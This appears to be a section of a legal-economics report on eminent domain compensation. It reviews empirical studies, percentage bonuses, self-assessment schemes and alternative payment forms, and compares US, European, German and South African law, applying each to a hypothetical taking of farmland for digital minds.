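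Munch attributes this to the cost of going to court. The city had to use its own legal department and get at least two appraisals, however little a parcel was worth. It could also combine similar parcels in one case and reuse a favourable ruling. The owner of a cheap parcel had to pay a lawyer for a minimum number of hours out of a small award, while the owner of an expensive one could afford better lawyers than the city's.

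These costs affect settlements too. The most the city will offer is the award it expects plus the cost it saves by avoiding a trial. The least the owner will accept is the expected award minus the owner's own saving. If both sides expect the same award and split the difference, then:

settlement = expected award + ½ × (city's saving − owner's saving)

An owner who has more to lose from a trial than the city does will therefore settle for less than a court would award.

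Munch's pattern did not appear in the New York settlements, where a property's value did not predict how well its owner did. Munch's estimates of market value also contain errors that could have distorted the pattern in either direction, and Munch expected the pattern to hold only where court costs were similar. So there is stronger evidence that payments are inaccurate than that they systematically favour expensive property.

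### Relocation aid and generous settlements

Garnett (2006), in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, argues that scholars have exaggerated the problem of underpaid owners by studying what the Constitution requires instead of what agencies do. Agencies may avoid taking property that people are especially attached to, often have to pay relocation aid, and may settle above market value to avoid a fight.

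Garnett's example of avoidance is Chicago in the 1950s, where expressways displaced thousands of Catholic parishioners but planners spared about four hundred Catholic churches and destroyed only five. When the planners proposed an expressway through St. Stanislaus Kostka, a church at the centre of Polish Chicago, parishioners organised, the cardinal went to the governor, and the road now bends around the church. In *Nicole Garnett, Guest-Blogging About Eminent Domain* (2007), a series of posts about the article, Ilya Somin replied that this shows only that officials avoid powerful owners. Catholics were a majority of Chicago's voters, whereas Detroit condemned several Catholic churches in Poletown. Garnett largely accepted this, but maintained that strong attachment makes opposition fiercer and so more likely to succeed. Garnett also conceded that a private home may not rally people as a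 parish church does.

The evidence on relocation aid is more favorable, at least for residents. Under federal law, agencies that use federal money must ensure that displaced people can get a comparable home that is decent, safe and large enough, even if it costs more than the old one. In a 1995 Department of Transportation study, nearly 90% of the homeowners surveyed said they had significantly upgraded their housing. Businesses did much worse. At the time, the law capped payments for re-establishing a business at $10,000, which almost all respondents in a survey of 224 businesses considered inadequate.

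To study settlements, Garnett collected figures from a project near South Bend, Indiana, where the vehicle maker AM General needed 52 parcels for a new Hummer factory. The company bought seven itself, at an average of 141% of their appraised value. The county bought the rest under the threat of condemnation and paid an average of 157%, including relocation aid. One owner received $56,000 for a house, plus $85,500 towards a replacement. Advisers had told the county that assembling land that is not for sale usually costs 20–25% more than market value, so these payments were generous even by private standards.

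This is one project, and Garnett does not claim that it is typical. The factory had to be built quickly, so the county had a strong reason to pay extra for speed. In New York, about 40% of owners settled above market value, as Garnett would predict, but more than half settled below it. If relocation aid came on top of those settlements, some residents did better than Chang's comparison suggests. On balance, Garnett is right that many owners receive more than the constitutional minimum, but the data do not show that most do.

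### India and Taiwan

In northern India, owners had much more to gain from going to court. *Litigation over Eminent Domain Compensation* (Singh 2013) covers all 1,660 judgments on the price of land that the Punjab and Haryana High Court issued in 2010 and 2011. Where the figures were available, the court's award was on average 266% higher than the government's in 2010 and 363% higher in 2011. The 2011 average falls to about 292% without one case in which the increase was more than 36,000%. The court never awarded less than the government had.

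India's Supreme Court had told both officials and judges to use either the official "circle rate" or the price of similar land, whichever was higher. The circle rate is a minimum value for calculating tax on land sales, and state governments update it only once every several years. Officials generally used it anyway, while judges looked at actual sales. Singh's figures show that an owner who couldn't afford to sue might have lost most of the land's value, but they cover only disputes that reached the High Court, so they don't show how much the government underpaid owners in general.

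Taiwan sets compensation by formula. Taipei pays 120% of an official land value, which is usually the same for every plot in a zone, plus the cost of rebuilding any structure as new. Lin (2009), in *The protection of property rights through compensation*, calculated what this formula would have paid for 4,177 properties that sold in two of the city's districts between 1994 and 2004. On average, it would have paid 17.5% less than the sale price in one district and 14.3% less in the other.

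The formula treated owners unequally. In the first district, about half of the owners would have received at least 10% less than their sale price, while 17% would have received at least 10% more. One reason may be that the formula ignores depreciation, which favours people with old buildings. These properties sold voluntarily, so Lin's study only simulates what owners would have received in condemnation. It still suggests that replacing appraisers with fixed rules can preserve the unequal treatment that Chang found in New York.

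### What people demand, and why

*Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights* (Nadler and Diamond, 2008) reports two experiments with online volunteers on what makes people resist a taking. In the first, 568 people imagined owning a $200,000 home that had been in the family for either 2 or 100 years. The county wanted the land for a children's hospital, a shopping mall, or an undisclosed purpose. It offered a very similar home nearby plus moving costs, and could condemn the property if they refused. Participants then said how much more money they would need to agree.

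About 19% wanted nothing more, roughly 36% wanted at least $100,000, and 9% would not sell at any price. Family history made a large difference:

| | Family owned the home for 2 years | Family owned the home for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra sum demanded | $27,200 | $75,500 |
| Refused any price | 5.2% | 13.7% |

The purpose affected the price much less. People wanted an average of $43,600 for the hospital, $56,000 for the mall and $46,400 when they did not know the purpose, and the hospital's lower average was not statistically significant. Slightly more people refused outright to move for the hospital than for the mall. But they thought the county had better motives, and was more justified in asking them to move, if it was building a hospital.

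In the second experiment, 313 people received a similar offer from a private developer. Refusals rose from 7% after two years of family ownership to 23% after a hundred, and the purpose again had only a weak effect. The researchers then told participants that the deal had collapsed and the government would force a sale for $200,000. Their average rating of the move's fairness fell from 4.5 to 2.6 on a nine-point scale. Even people who had owned the home for two years and would make way for a hospital tended to call the taking wrong. But the payment had also become less generous, so compulsion may not explain the whole fall.

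The experiments used imaginary homes and money, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what real owners would accept. The comparison between groups is more useful, and it suggests that people can approve of a project without becoming willing to sell their homes for less. The same might be true of a site for digital minds, although the experiments did not test this. The family that owns the farm might think the minds deserve a good life and still refuse to sell for less than $520,000.

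Other researchers disagree about how much ownership matters. *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact* (Levine-Schnur and Wagner, 2025) cites a 2016 experiment by Logan Strother in which the purpose of a taking strongly affected people's attitudes to it, but neither the type of property nor imagining oneself as the owner had any effect. Levine-Schnur and Wagner conclude that both the purpose and the property probably matter. Nadler and Diamond also found that the purpose changed people's attitudes, though it did not clearly change the price they wanted.

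Levine-Schnur and Wagner also studied 29 years of takings in New York City. Takings for economic development became about 90% less likely after *Kelo*, even though the state passed no reform. Public anger may have restrained officials, but the city may also have run out of suitable projects. The takings that went ahead had no detectable effect on the number of nearby jobs or businesses. This weakens the bargain that Fennell describes, in which owners accept less than full payment because they share in the benefits of public projects.

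### Who loses their homes?

Somin estimates that federally funded urban renewal alone has forced 3.5 to 4 million people from their homes since 1949. In its early years, most of the families it displaced were nonwhite. Nadler and Diamond report that after the clearance in *Berman*, the developer built 5,900 homes in the area, but the former residents could afford only 310 of them.

These figures cannot show what would have happened without the takings, because officials tend to choose neighbourhoods that are already in decline. Chen and Yeh (2016), in *Government Expropriation Increases Economic Growth and Racial Inequality*, avoid this problem by using the random assignment of judges to federal appeals cases. Some judges are more likely than others to uphold takings, so chance makes condemnation easier in some regions than in others. They studied more than 130 physical takings cases between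 1975 and 2008. Rulings in the government's favour led to more takings, faster economic growth and higher property values, but members of racial minorities became more likely to be displaced, unemployed and living in public housing. Rulings that made it easier to regulate property without paying owners also increased growth, but not displacement or racial inequality.

The evidence on income is weaker. The Institute for Justice's *Empire State Eminent Domain* found that residents of New York City neighbourhoods under threat of condemnation for private development were disproportionately poor, less educated and from ethnic or racial minorities. The Institute campaigns against such takings, and its study covers people at risk, not only those who lost their homes.

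Paying owners more would not help the tenants who also have to leave. Most residential buildings in Chicago's renewal areas housed tenants, so landlords often received the low payments that Munch found for cheap property. The tenants lost their homes but owned nothing the city had to buy. The farm family has a claim to the land's value, but a family renting a farm or an apartment on the same site might receive little beyond relocation aid.

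### Takers with cheaper lawyers and better information

No data exist on takings for digital minds, so any conclusion about them is an inference from these human cases. If the project that wants the farm used AI systems to value property and prepare lawsuits, it could adapt one case to hundreds of owners at very little extra cost, while each owner would still need a lawyer and an appraiser. Chicago had the same advantage to a smaller degree.

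Munch's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a trial costs any owner $20,000, and both sides expect the court to award market value:

| Property | Market value | Settlement if a trial costs the project $20,000 | Settlement if a trial costs the project $2,000 | Owner's loss in the cheaper case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $400,000 | $400,000 | $391,000 | 2% |
| Small house | $60,000 | $60,000 | $51,000 | 15% |

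The owner of the house loses a much larger share because the cost of a trial doesn't fall with the value of the property. If the project could also work out the least each owner would accept, and credibly refuse to pay more, it could get the farm for $380,000 and the house for $40,000. Cheap litigation might also let the project present a stronger case at trial, which would lower the award itself.

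Better information could help some owners. In Chang's court cases, the agencies' figures were closer to market value than the owners' claims, and more accurate appraisals could prevent some of the extreme underpayments in New York. *Advancing Computation Of Just Compensation* (2025) proposes using AI to value condemned property, partly because governments tend to undervalue it when data are imperfect. But if the project's own systems supplied the appraisal, an owner would need an independent way to check it.

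Owners might also get AI lawyers. If that cut their trial costs to $2,000 too, both settlements in the example would return to market value. Many states already make the government pay an owner's legal fees if the court awards more than the government's final offer, which gives a taker less reason to exploit the cost of a trial. This protection depends on the court getting the price right, since an owner who rejects a low offer and then receives an equally low award may also have to pay their own lawyer.

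## Which forms of payment would do better than market value in cash?

More accurate appraisals would bring payments closer to market value, but the farm family would still receive $120,000 less than its reserve price. Some states now add a percentage to market value to narrow gaps like this. Scholars have also proposed letting owners name their own price, or letting neighbours vote on a sale and share the gain. If land prices are rising quickly, the form and timing of the payment can matter as much as the amount.

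### Percentage bonuses

In November 2006, the year after *Kelo*, 80% of Michigan's voters approved a constitutional amendment on eminent domain, according to the Mackinac Center's *Michigan Constitution of 1963 / Article X § 2*. The amended text, in the Michigan Legislature's *Constitution of Michigan of 1963*, guarantees at least 125% of market value to anyone whose principal residence is taken. It also says that transferring property to a private entity for economic development is not a public use, so a private project for digital minds might not be allowed to take homes even at that price.

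Indiana pays more than market value for some land that it takes from one private person to give to another for a use the law does not count as public. The statute, reprinted by FindLaw, sets payment at 150% of market value for homes, 125% for farmland and 100% for anything else, plus relocation costs and business losses. Under the definition in Justia's *2024 Indiana Code* (2024), utilities and pipelines count as public uses but economic development does not. These rates would therefore not apply to land taken for a data centre's power line, but they probably would apply to a site handed to a private company that ran digital minds.

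Missouri pays 125% of market value for a homestead. If the same family has owned a property for at least fifty years and can no longer use it as before, the state adds another 50% for "heritage value". Since 2022, owners of farmland have also received 150% when certain electric companies take it to build new facilities, according to FindLaw. In one case, St. Louis County condemned land that a family had owned for 106 years and kept as a tribute to a grandfather. The state's highest court upheld a judgment of $2.1 million, including $650,000 for heritage value, according to the law firm Denlow's *Missouri Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds St. Louis County Judgment of $2.1 Million*.

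For the farm in the example, a 125% rule would pay $500,000, which is $20,000 less than the family's reserve price. A 150% rule would pay $600,000, or $80,000 more than the family would have accepted. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1622* proposed adding one percentage point for each year that a family had owned its farmland. After thirty years, that formula would pay $520,000, but it would match the family's reserve price only by coincidence, because it does not measure what anyone would accept.

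Bonuses also make the payment depend heavily on how the law classifies a property. The Guzzo family owned 8.65 acres in St. John, Indiana, with a house that had stood empty since 2009. The town took the land in 2014 and deposited $745,000. The family asked for the rate for homes or the rate for farmland, but an appeals court refused both because nobody lived in the house or farmed the land, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA: Judgment affirmed in eminent domain action*. If the deposit equaled the property's market value, the rate for homes would have added $372,500. The legislature later extended that rate to all residential property, and the Indiana Supreme Court sent the case back to be decided under the amended law, as FindLaw records. The broader category is easier to apply, but a landlord who lives elsewhere now gets the same bonus as a family that has never moved.

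A bonus also carries over any error in the appraisal. If an appraiser values a house 30% too low, a 25% bonus leaves the owner with only 87.5% of its true market value. The agency taking the land may not bear the extra cost, since federal highway money can reimburse states for these bonuses, according to the National Academies Press.

### An equal sum for each person

Lee objects that percentage bonuses pay rich owners more than poor owners for the same loss. Suppose five percentage points of a bonus are meant to make up for lost autonomy. The owner of a $1,000,000 property would receive $50,000, and a neighbour with a $100,000 property would receive $5,000, although there is no reason to think the first owner's freedom is worth ten times as much. A bonus for sentimental attachment has the same problem. If someone found oil under a house and its price doubled, the bonus would double too,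 even though the owner loved the house no more.

A defender of percentages could reply that rich people need more money to feel equally compensated, because each dollar means less to them. Lee answers that American courts do not usually adjust damages for wealth. The payment for autonomy is also meant to show equal respect, not to cancel out each owner's distress.

Maciá's 22% estimate expresses one average loss as a share of the average home's value. It doesn't show that people in expensive houses lose more, so it isn't evidence for a percentage. A percentage makes better sense for costs that rise with the price of a house, such as an agent's commission.

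Some scholars would base the percentage on how long the owner has lived in the property. *The Pitfalls of Objectively Measured Just Compensation* (Ackerman, 2025) recommends a multiple of market value that depends on the length of occupancy, and the legal scholar Thomas Merrill has proposed adding one percentage point per year. Lee replies that market prices already include the attachment of typical sellers. Under Lee's correction, if sellers in an area had usually stayed for seven years, an owner of fifteen years should receive 108% of market value instead of 115%, and an owner of three years should receive only 96%. A state could not pay the three-year owner 96%, because that is below the constitutional minimum.

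Lee would instead pay everyone the same fixed sum for lost autonomy. If the state also pays for attachment, Lee would give equal sums to people with equally strong attachments. Because people form attachments, each resident would receive the payment for attachment. Suppose a legislature set the total at $30,000 per resident. A family of four on the farm would receive an extra $120,000, which would bring it exactly to its reserve price. A single farmer with the same reserve price would be $90,000 short. But four people in a $60,000 house would also receive $120,000, compared with $15,000 from a 25% bonus. The legislature could also include tenants.

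Lee adds that a sum the payer hardly notices may fail to show respect. This could be a problem for transfers to digital minds, because a taker whose project gained $20,000,000 from one farm might barely notice paying $120,000. Lee also warns against payments so large that they become a windfall for the owner. If the taker were rich enough, any payment large enough for it to notice would be a windfall.

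### Prices that owners name

Bonuses and fixed sums rely on averages. A state could instead ask each owner what the property is worth to them, but an owner who expects a taking has a reason to exaggerate. Self-assessment is meant to make exaggeration expensive. In its simplest form, owners regularly declare a value, pay property tax on it, and receive that value if the state takes the property.

The result depends on how the tax rate compares with the chance of a taking. Suppose an owner has a reserve price R and declares a value V. If the chance of a taking in a given year is p and the tax rate is t, the owner's average gain for the year is:

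p × (V − R) − t × V

Each extra dollar in the declaration adds p dollars of expected compensation and costs t dollars in tax. An owner who cares only about average results will therefore declare as little as possible if p is smaller than t, and as much as possible if p is larger. The owner's reserve price, which the system is supposed to reveal, doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose the farm is taxed at 1% a year and has a 0.1% chance of being taken each year. Raising the declaration from $400,000 to $520,000 would cost the family $1,200 a year in tax and add only $120 a year in expected compensation. In *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, Chang (2010) found that most landowners declared less than market value under a similar system in Taiwan from 1954 to 1977. The main reason was that condemnation was too unlikely, given the tax rate, to make higher declarations worthwhile.

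Posner and Weyl (2016) would make it riskier for owners to declare low values by requiring them to sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) objects that people would then live with a large risk of a stranger buying the things their lives depend on. They might protect themselves by collecting possessions so peculiar that nobody else would want them.

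Wealthy digital minds would make this risk worse. To keep the project from taking the farm, the family would have to declare more than the $2,000,000 the land is worth to the project. A 1% tax on that declared value would be over $20,000 a year, as much as the farm could earn in rent.

In *Taking Compensation Private*, Bell and Parchomovsky propose letting the owner name a price after the government has chosen the property. The government could then pay that price or leave the property alone. If it declined, the owner could never sell for less than that price, adjusted for changes in local house prices, and would pay property tax on a discounted version of it. A family whose demand for $1,900,000 was refused would face a much higher tax bill and might never find a buyer. But the ban on cheaper sales would hardly worry a family that intended to stay for life. The government could also refuse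 the price only if the project could go ahead without that farm, so a single high price might still block a project that needed forty farms.

Epstein (2014), in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, argues that any workable scheme must "bite both ways". It has to discourage owners from declaring too little or too much, and also restrain whoever wants to force the sale. Taiwan's system failed the first requirement because the tax discouraged high declarations, while the small chance of a taking did little to discourage low ones. Epstein also found that, despite academic interest in self-assessment, nobody was moving to try it in an active property market, even as an experiment.

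A related design raises taxes on owners who refuse an offer. In laboratory experiments, Winn raised the taxable value of a landowner's property to match any offer the owner rejected. Buyers assembled land almost 60% more often. Owners held out just as often, but for smaller sums. Gains from trade rose by 22.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Such experiments can show how people bargain for profit, but the participants' own homes are not at stake. Outside the laboratory, the tax would fall on owners who are attached to their property as well as on those who are bluffing.

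### Votes among neighbours

*Land Assembly Districts* (Heller and Hills 2008) proposes a different solution for land split among too many owners. Neighbours would form a district, somewhat like a condominium association, and decide together whether to sell. They could veto a project they did not think worthwhile, and would share the benefits of one they accepted. No single owner could hold out, but the group could bargain for part of the gain that courts now leave with the taker.

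Suppose forty farms with a market value of $400,000 each form a district, and a project would pay up to $40,000,000 for them all, or $1,000,000 per farm. Thirty owners would accept $420,000, while ten, including the family, want at least $520,000. If the district sells for $700,000 per farm, everyone gains, and the family receives $180,000 more than its minimum. But under majority rule, the thirty could also sell the district for $480,000 per farm. The family would then receive $40,000 less than its minimum, and its neighbours, rather than the state, would have forced it to sell.

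Requiring a larger majority would better protect owners who are attached to their property, but would make it easier for a few people to hold out. *Invited Takings* (Chen) describes China's "invited takings", in which owners decide by supermajority vote and dissenters face eminent domain. *Direct Voting by Property Owners* (Merrill 2010) studies an American vote by property owners, held in New Haven, on whether to create a historic preservation district, and considers whether similar votes could settle disputes over eminent domain.

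The rules would also have to stop a buyer from taking control of the vote. A company that wanted the forty farms for digital minds could quietly buy twenty-one of them, then outvote the remaining owners and sell the whole site to itself at a low price. Courts would still have to decide when the state could bypass the district and condemn land directly. And a vote wouldn't help the family if the project needed only their farm, because no neighbours would be involved.

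### When land prices outrun cash

Suppose the family receives $400,000 in cash, and land prices then rise by 30% a year while money in the bank earns 5%. Both rates are illustrative. After two years, the family would have $400,000 × 1.05², or $441,000. An equivalent farm would cost $400,000 × 1.30², or $676,000, so the family would be $235,000 short.

The family could avoid this loss by buying another farm immediately, if it received the money on time and could find one for sale. That would be harder if the court took years to set the price, or if the same programme were taking many farms at once. Cash can also be the better asset. If land prices fell by 30% a year instead, an equivalent farm would cost $196,000 after two years, and the family would have $441,000.

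Prompt payment with interest has the firmest legal basis of the remedies, because it is already part of the faster federal route. Suppose an agency deposits $300,000 for the farm and the court sets the price at $400,000 two years later. With 5% annual interest, the family would receive $110,250 for the missing $100,000, but the land that $100,000 could have bought at the start would now cost $169,000. Interest at the rate paid on cash therefore only partly makes up for the delay. A large early deposit helps much more, because the family can spend it before prices rise.

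Replacement in kind gives the owner land instead of money. Indiana allows this for farmland if the owner requests it and both sides agree. The statute requires equal acreage but does not explicitly require equally good soil. A family that chose land would also give up the 125% cash payment. At the illustrative rates, $500,000 in cash would grow to $525,000 after one year, while land that started at $400,000 would be worth $520,000. After two years, the land would be worth $676,000 and the cash $551,250. Minnesota guarantees owners who must relocate enough money to buy a comparable property in the community, according to the National Academies Press. This protects them if market value would not buy a similar home, but not if they wait to buy while prices rise.

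Shares in the project would let owners gain if it succeeded. In one version, a development corporation would take over the land, and each former owner would hold shares in proportion to their property. If forty equal farms went into the corporation, the family would own one-fortieth. Its stake would be worth $1,000,000 if the corporation sold the site for $40,000,000, but only $300,000 if the project collapsed and the land sold for $12,000,000. Shares in New London's failed development would probably have been a poor substitute for cash. Shares also pay owners only out of profits, so they might pay nothing if a site gave digital minds wonderful lives but earned no money.

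An annuity would pay the family every year instead of all at once, and a state could tie the payments to an index of land prices. Bell and Parchomovsky's proposal also uses an index, but only to adjust the minimum resale price. Suppose the family received $20,000 in the first year, about what the farm could earn in rent. At the illustrative growth rate, the payment two years later would be $33,800, while a fixed annuity would still pay $20,000. The family would depend on the payer staying solvent and on the index matching the kind of land the family wanted. The payer would owe a growing sum, but it would also hold land that was rising in value.

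| Form of payment | Legal precedent | After two years at the illustrative rates | Main risk left with the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cash, kept in the bank | Ordinary federal rule | $441,000 | Land prices rise before the owner buys again |
| Cash two years late, with 5% interest | Interest on late compensation | $441,000 | The same, with no chance to buy early |
| Equivalent farmland | Indiana, if both sides agree | $676,000 | Poorer land, or a fall in land prices |
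| Shares in the project | Apparently none in American takings law | Depends on the project | The project fails or earns no profit |
| Indexed annuity | Apparently none in American takings law | $33,800 a year, up from $20,000 | The payer defaults, or the index is a poor match |

Since the federal rule calls for money at the time of the taking, a state could probably pay in land, shares or an annuity only if the owner agreed. Owners would also need to choose on the day of the taking. Otherwise, they could wait to see whether land or cash did better and take the more valuable one at the public's expense.

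Replacement land worth $400,000 would protect the family against rising prices but would not pay for its attachment to the old farm. Adding $30,000 for each of four residents would bring the total to the family's reserve price. This combination would work for one farm or a few. If a programme for digital minds needed most of the farmland in a region, the state might have to take replacement farms from other families.

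## How do other legal systems pay for redistribution?

A programme that took most of a region's farmland for digital minds would resemble a land reform, in which a state transfers property to a class of people it thinks need or deserve it more. Under the Fifth Amendment, an owner is due market value whether the land becomes a highway or goes to former tenants, as in Hawaii. Some other legal systems let a redistributive aim lower the payment, occasionally to nothing.

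### The European fair-balance test

Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state deprive people of their possessions only "in the public interest" and under conditions laid down by law. The article does not mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the treaty, derived a duty to pay from the idea of a fair balance between the community's interests and the owner's rights. A taking upsets that balance if it puts "an individual and excessive burden" on the owner, and low compensation can make the burden excessive.

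In *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to English leaseholds. The buyer of a long lease typically pays a large sum at the start, then a low rent for decades, and must maintain the house. When the lease ends, the house goes back to the landlord, who pays nothing for it. In 1967, Parliament gave most long leaseholders living in houses the right to buy out the landlord, even without the landlord's consent. The government reasoned that the land morally belonged to the landlord, but the house belonged to the leaseholders who had paid to build or maintain it. Buyers of cheaper houses therefore paid roughly the value of the site and nothing for the building. When Parliament extended the right to more expensive houses in 1974, it set a price closer to market value.

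The trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate in Belgravia, a wealthy part of London, lost about 80 properties this way between 1979 and 1983. They put their losses at £1,479,407 on 28 sales under the 1967 formula (about £53,000 each) and £1,050,496 on 52 sales under the 1974 formula (about £20,000 each). In at least 25 cases, the leaseholder resold the property within a year. One had paid £9,000 for the lease, moved in three months before the government announced the reform, and made a profit of £116,000.

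The Court ruled against the trustees. A state may not take property only to confer a private benefit, but a forced transfer between private people can serve the public interest as part of a social justice policy, even if the wider community never uses the property. The judges would accept Parliament's view of what was just unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". They held that owners must normally receive a sum reasonably related to the property's value, but that economic reform or greater social justice "may call for less than reimbursement of the full market value."

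The trustees also argued that a forced sale went too far, because tenants already had the right to stay on at a fair rent when a lease ended. The judges replied that Parliament did not have to choose the mildest remedy. They also accepted that the law did not try to separate deserving tenants from undeserving ones, an approach Parliament had rejected as slow, uncertain and likely to cause lawsuits. This deference makes large reforms workable, but it also let some recent buyers collect gains that the argument about decades of maintenance did not justify.

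A legislature that wanted to pay owners less than market value in a transfer to digital minds could cite *James*. But Parliament let the leaseholders pay little for their houses because it thought they and their predecessors had already paid for them, whereas a super-beneficiary's claim rests on what it would gain in the future. Judges might still accept the claim, since "social justice" is broad enough to cover need as well as past contributions. But the Court spoke of social justice "within the community", so the legislature would have to show that the community included digital minds.

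### When half the market value was too little

In *Scordino v. Italy (No. 1)* (2006), twenty years after *James*, the European Court of Human Rights set a limit on compensation below market value. Italy had taken a family's land for a cooperative to build housing on. The land was worth an estimated 165,755 lire per square metre, and the family received 82,890. The state then taxed the payment at 20%, leaving the family with about 40% of the market value. The Italian government argued that paying less than full value reflected a "community spirit".

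The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had violated the family's property rights. It called the case a "distinct expropriation", meaning one that was not part of any economic, social or political reform, and therefore found no reason to pay less than market value. Under Italy's formula, an owner would also have received the same reduced rate whether the state was building a road or housing the poor. The Court later applied the same reasoning to other Italian owners in *Compostella and Salamone v. Italy*.

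The Court has allowed states to pay nothing only in exceptional circumstances. In *Jahn and Others v. Germany* (2005), it accepted that Germany could take land without compensation from people who had inherited it under East German rules, because of the unique circumstances of reunification. Even market value may sometimes be too little. In *Lallement v. France* (2002), the Court ruled in favour of a dairy farmer who had lost much of his land to a road, because the payment did not cover the loss of his livelihood.

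A European state that took only the family's farm for a digital-minds project therefore could not justify paying only $200,000 for it as social justice. The state would have a better case if it took thousands of farms under a national programme whose rules explained why the recipients had a claim on them. The Court has not set a minimum percentage for such programmes, so nobody can say in advance whether $300,000 would be enough.

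### Britain's leasehold reform of 2024

Parliament went further in the Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act 2024, which would lower what leaseholders pay to buy out their landlords or extend their leases. The most disputed change would end the landlord's share of "marriage value", the extra value created when one person holds both the lease and the landlord's interest. Suppose a flat is worth £500,000 to someone who holds both. With 70 years left, the lease alone is worth £420,000 and the landlord's interest £40,000, so the marriage value is £40,000. Under the existing rules for leases with 80 years or less to run, the landlord receives half of the marriage value, for a total of £60,000. Under the 2024 Act, the landlord would receive £40,000.

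The existing rule gives the landlord part of a surplus that American courts leave with the taker, as they did in the case of the Boston street. Under a similar rule, the family would receive the farm's $400,000 market value plus half of the project's $1,600,000 gain, or $1,200,000 in all. Abolishing marriage value would move Britain closer to the American rule.

The Act also caps the annual ground rent that counts towards the price at 0.1% of the property's value, and ends the leaseholder's duty to pay the landlord's valuation and legal fees for the sale. Six groups of landlords challenged these changes under the Convention. The High Court dismissed all their claims in *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* (2025). The judges reasoned that marriage value exists only because a lease loses value as it runs down, which was the unfairness Parliament wanted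 to correct. They concluded that a price without marriage value would still be reasonably related to market value.

Two of the smaller claims were about how precisely a redistributive law must choose who gains and who loses. Charities asked for an exemption because they use the income from their properties for good causes. Another landlord objected that some leaseholders were businesses that sublet many properties, not homeowners. The High Court rejected both arguments, partly because exceptions for business tenants would have undermined the reform. A transfer programme for digital minds could likewise survive in court even if some of its benefits went to companies that needed no help, or if some of the owners who lost property were doing more good with it.

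In April 2026, the Court of Appeal gave the landlords permission to appeal on all grounds, according to Ashfords' *Lease extensions*. *Leasehold reform hub*, from the surveyors' professional body RICS, says the appeal was due to be heard in early June, but *Court of Appeal grants permission to appeal in leasehold reform human rights*, from the law firm Ashley Wilson, gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date. No ruling appears to have been reported.

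The changes to the price are not yet in force either. In July 2026, the housing minister blamed this on a few flaws in the Act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Draft Commonhold and Leasehold Reform Bill*. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Beginning of the end for thousand year old leasehold system* (2026) announced a new bill that would correct the flaws and scrap marriage value. The bill would cap ground rents at £250 a year from 2028 and reduce them to zero after 40 years. The cap would move wealth from landlords to leaseholders without a forced sale, so there would be no price to dispute, but landlords could still argue that it was an unfair burden.

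### Germany's two routes

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows expropriation only for the public good and only under a statute that fixes the type and extent of compensation. The compensation must fairly balance the interests of the public and the owner. In a 1968 case about dikes in Hamburg, the Federal Constitutional Court said that this balance does not always require market value. In practice, the federal building code requires compensation at market value plus certain financial losses, such as those from moving a business.

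German judges have been stricter than the *Kelo* majority about taking property for economic development. In 1987, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for landowners near Boxberg, where the carmaker Daimler-Benz wanted a test track. The court accepted that a private company's project could serve the public good by creating jobs. But because the public would benefit only indirectly, the legislature had to define that purpose clearly and make sure the benefit lasted, and the existing planning law did neither. A German project for digital minds would probably need its own statute.

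Article 15 deals more directly with redistribution. It lets a legislature move land, natural resources and means of production into public ownership or another form of collective enterprise. Compensation must strike the same fair balance. No legislature used the article in the seventy years after the Basic Law took effect in 1949. But in 2021, about 59% of voters in a Berlin referendum supported taking over the homes of companies that owned more than 3,000 flats each. The city had estimated the cost at roughly 29 to 36 billion euros, while campaigners wanted to pay far less than market value. In 2023, most members of an expert commission concluded that the Basic Law allowed such a takeover and did not require compensation at full market value.

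If that reading is correct, Article 15 could be the easier German route for a large programme. A data centre is plausibly a means of production, and the state could take many of them at a reduced price and run digital minds there. But property taken under the article must go into some form of collective ownership, so a digital mind could not become its private owner. The article also would not cover the farm family's home unless judges treated the house as part of the land.

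### South Africa and nil compensation

Section 25 of South Africa's constitution requires compensation for expropriation to be "just and equitable". Market value is only one of five listed factors, along with how the owner uses the property now, how people acquired and used it in the past, how much the state invested in it, and the purpose of the expropriation. Under the same section, the public interest includes the country's commitment to land reform. The amount of compensation may therefore depend openly on who will receive the land and why.

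Judges have nevertheless stayed close to the market price. In 2016, the Land Claims Court set compensation for part of a farm that was going to a labour tenant, whose family had worked there in return for the right to live on and use some of the land. The court valued the land at 1.8 million rand but awarded 1.5 million, partly because the owner had paid much less for the farm. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Appeal raised the award to the full 1.8 million because it saw no facts that justified the deduction.

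The Government Gazette's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2025) would make larger deductions easier to defend. Section 12(3) says that it may be just and equitable to pay nothing for land that the state expropriates in the public interest, and gives four examples:

- The owner is not using the land and mainly wants to profit from a rise in its price.
- A public body received the land for free, doesn't use it for its core work and is unlikely to need it.
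- The owner has abandoned the land by failing to exercise control over it, despite being able to.
- The land is worth no more than the present value of what the state has invested in buying or improving it.

None of these examples describes a family that works its own farm, unless the state paid for most of the farm's value. But the list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept other reasons for paying nothing. Under the first example, an investor who bought a potential computing site, such as vacant land beside a power station, and waited for its price to rise might receive nothing, even if the state took the land for digital minds. The subsection applies only to land, so it would not let the state take chips or servers for free.

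President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Act in January 2025, but it takes effect only on a date he sets. More than a year later, he had not set one, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*. The Democratic Alliance, a political party, and AfriForum (2026), a group that campaigns mainly for Afrikaners, have challenged the Act in court. In June 2026, AfriForum asked the Western Cape High Court to declare the Act invalid and responded to the president's proposal that judges repair part of it by reading words into it.

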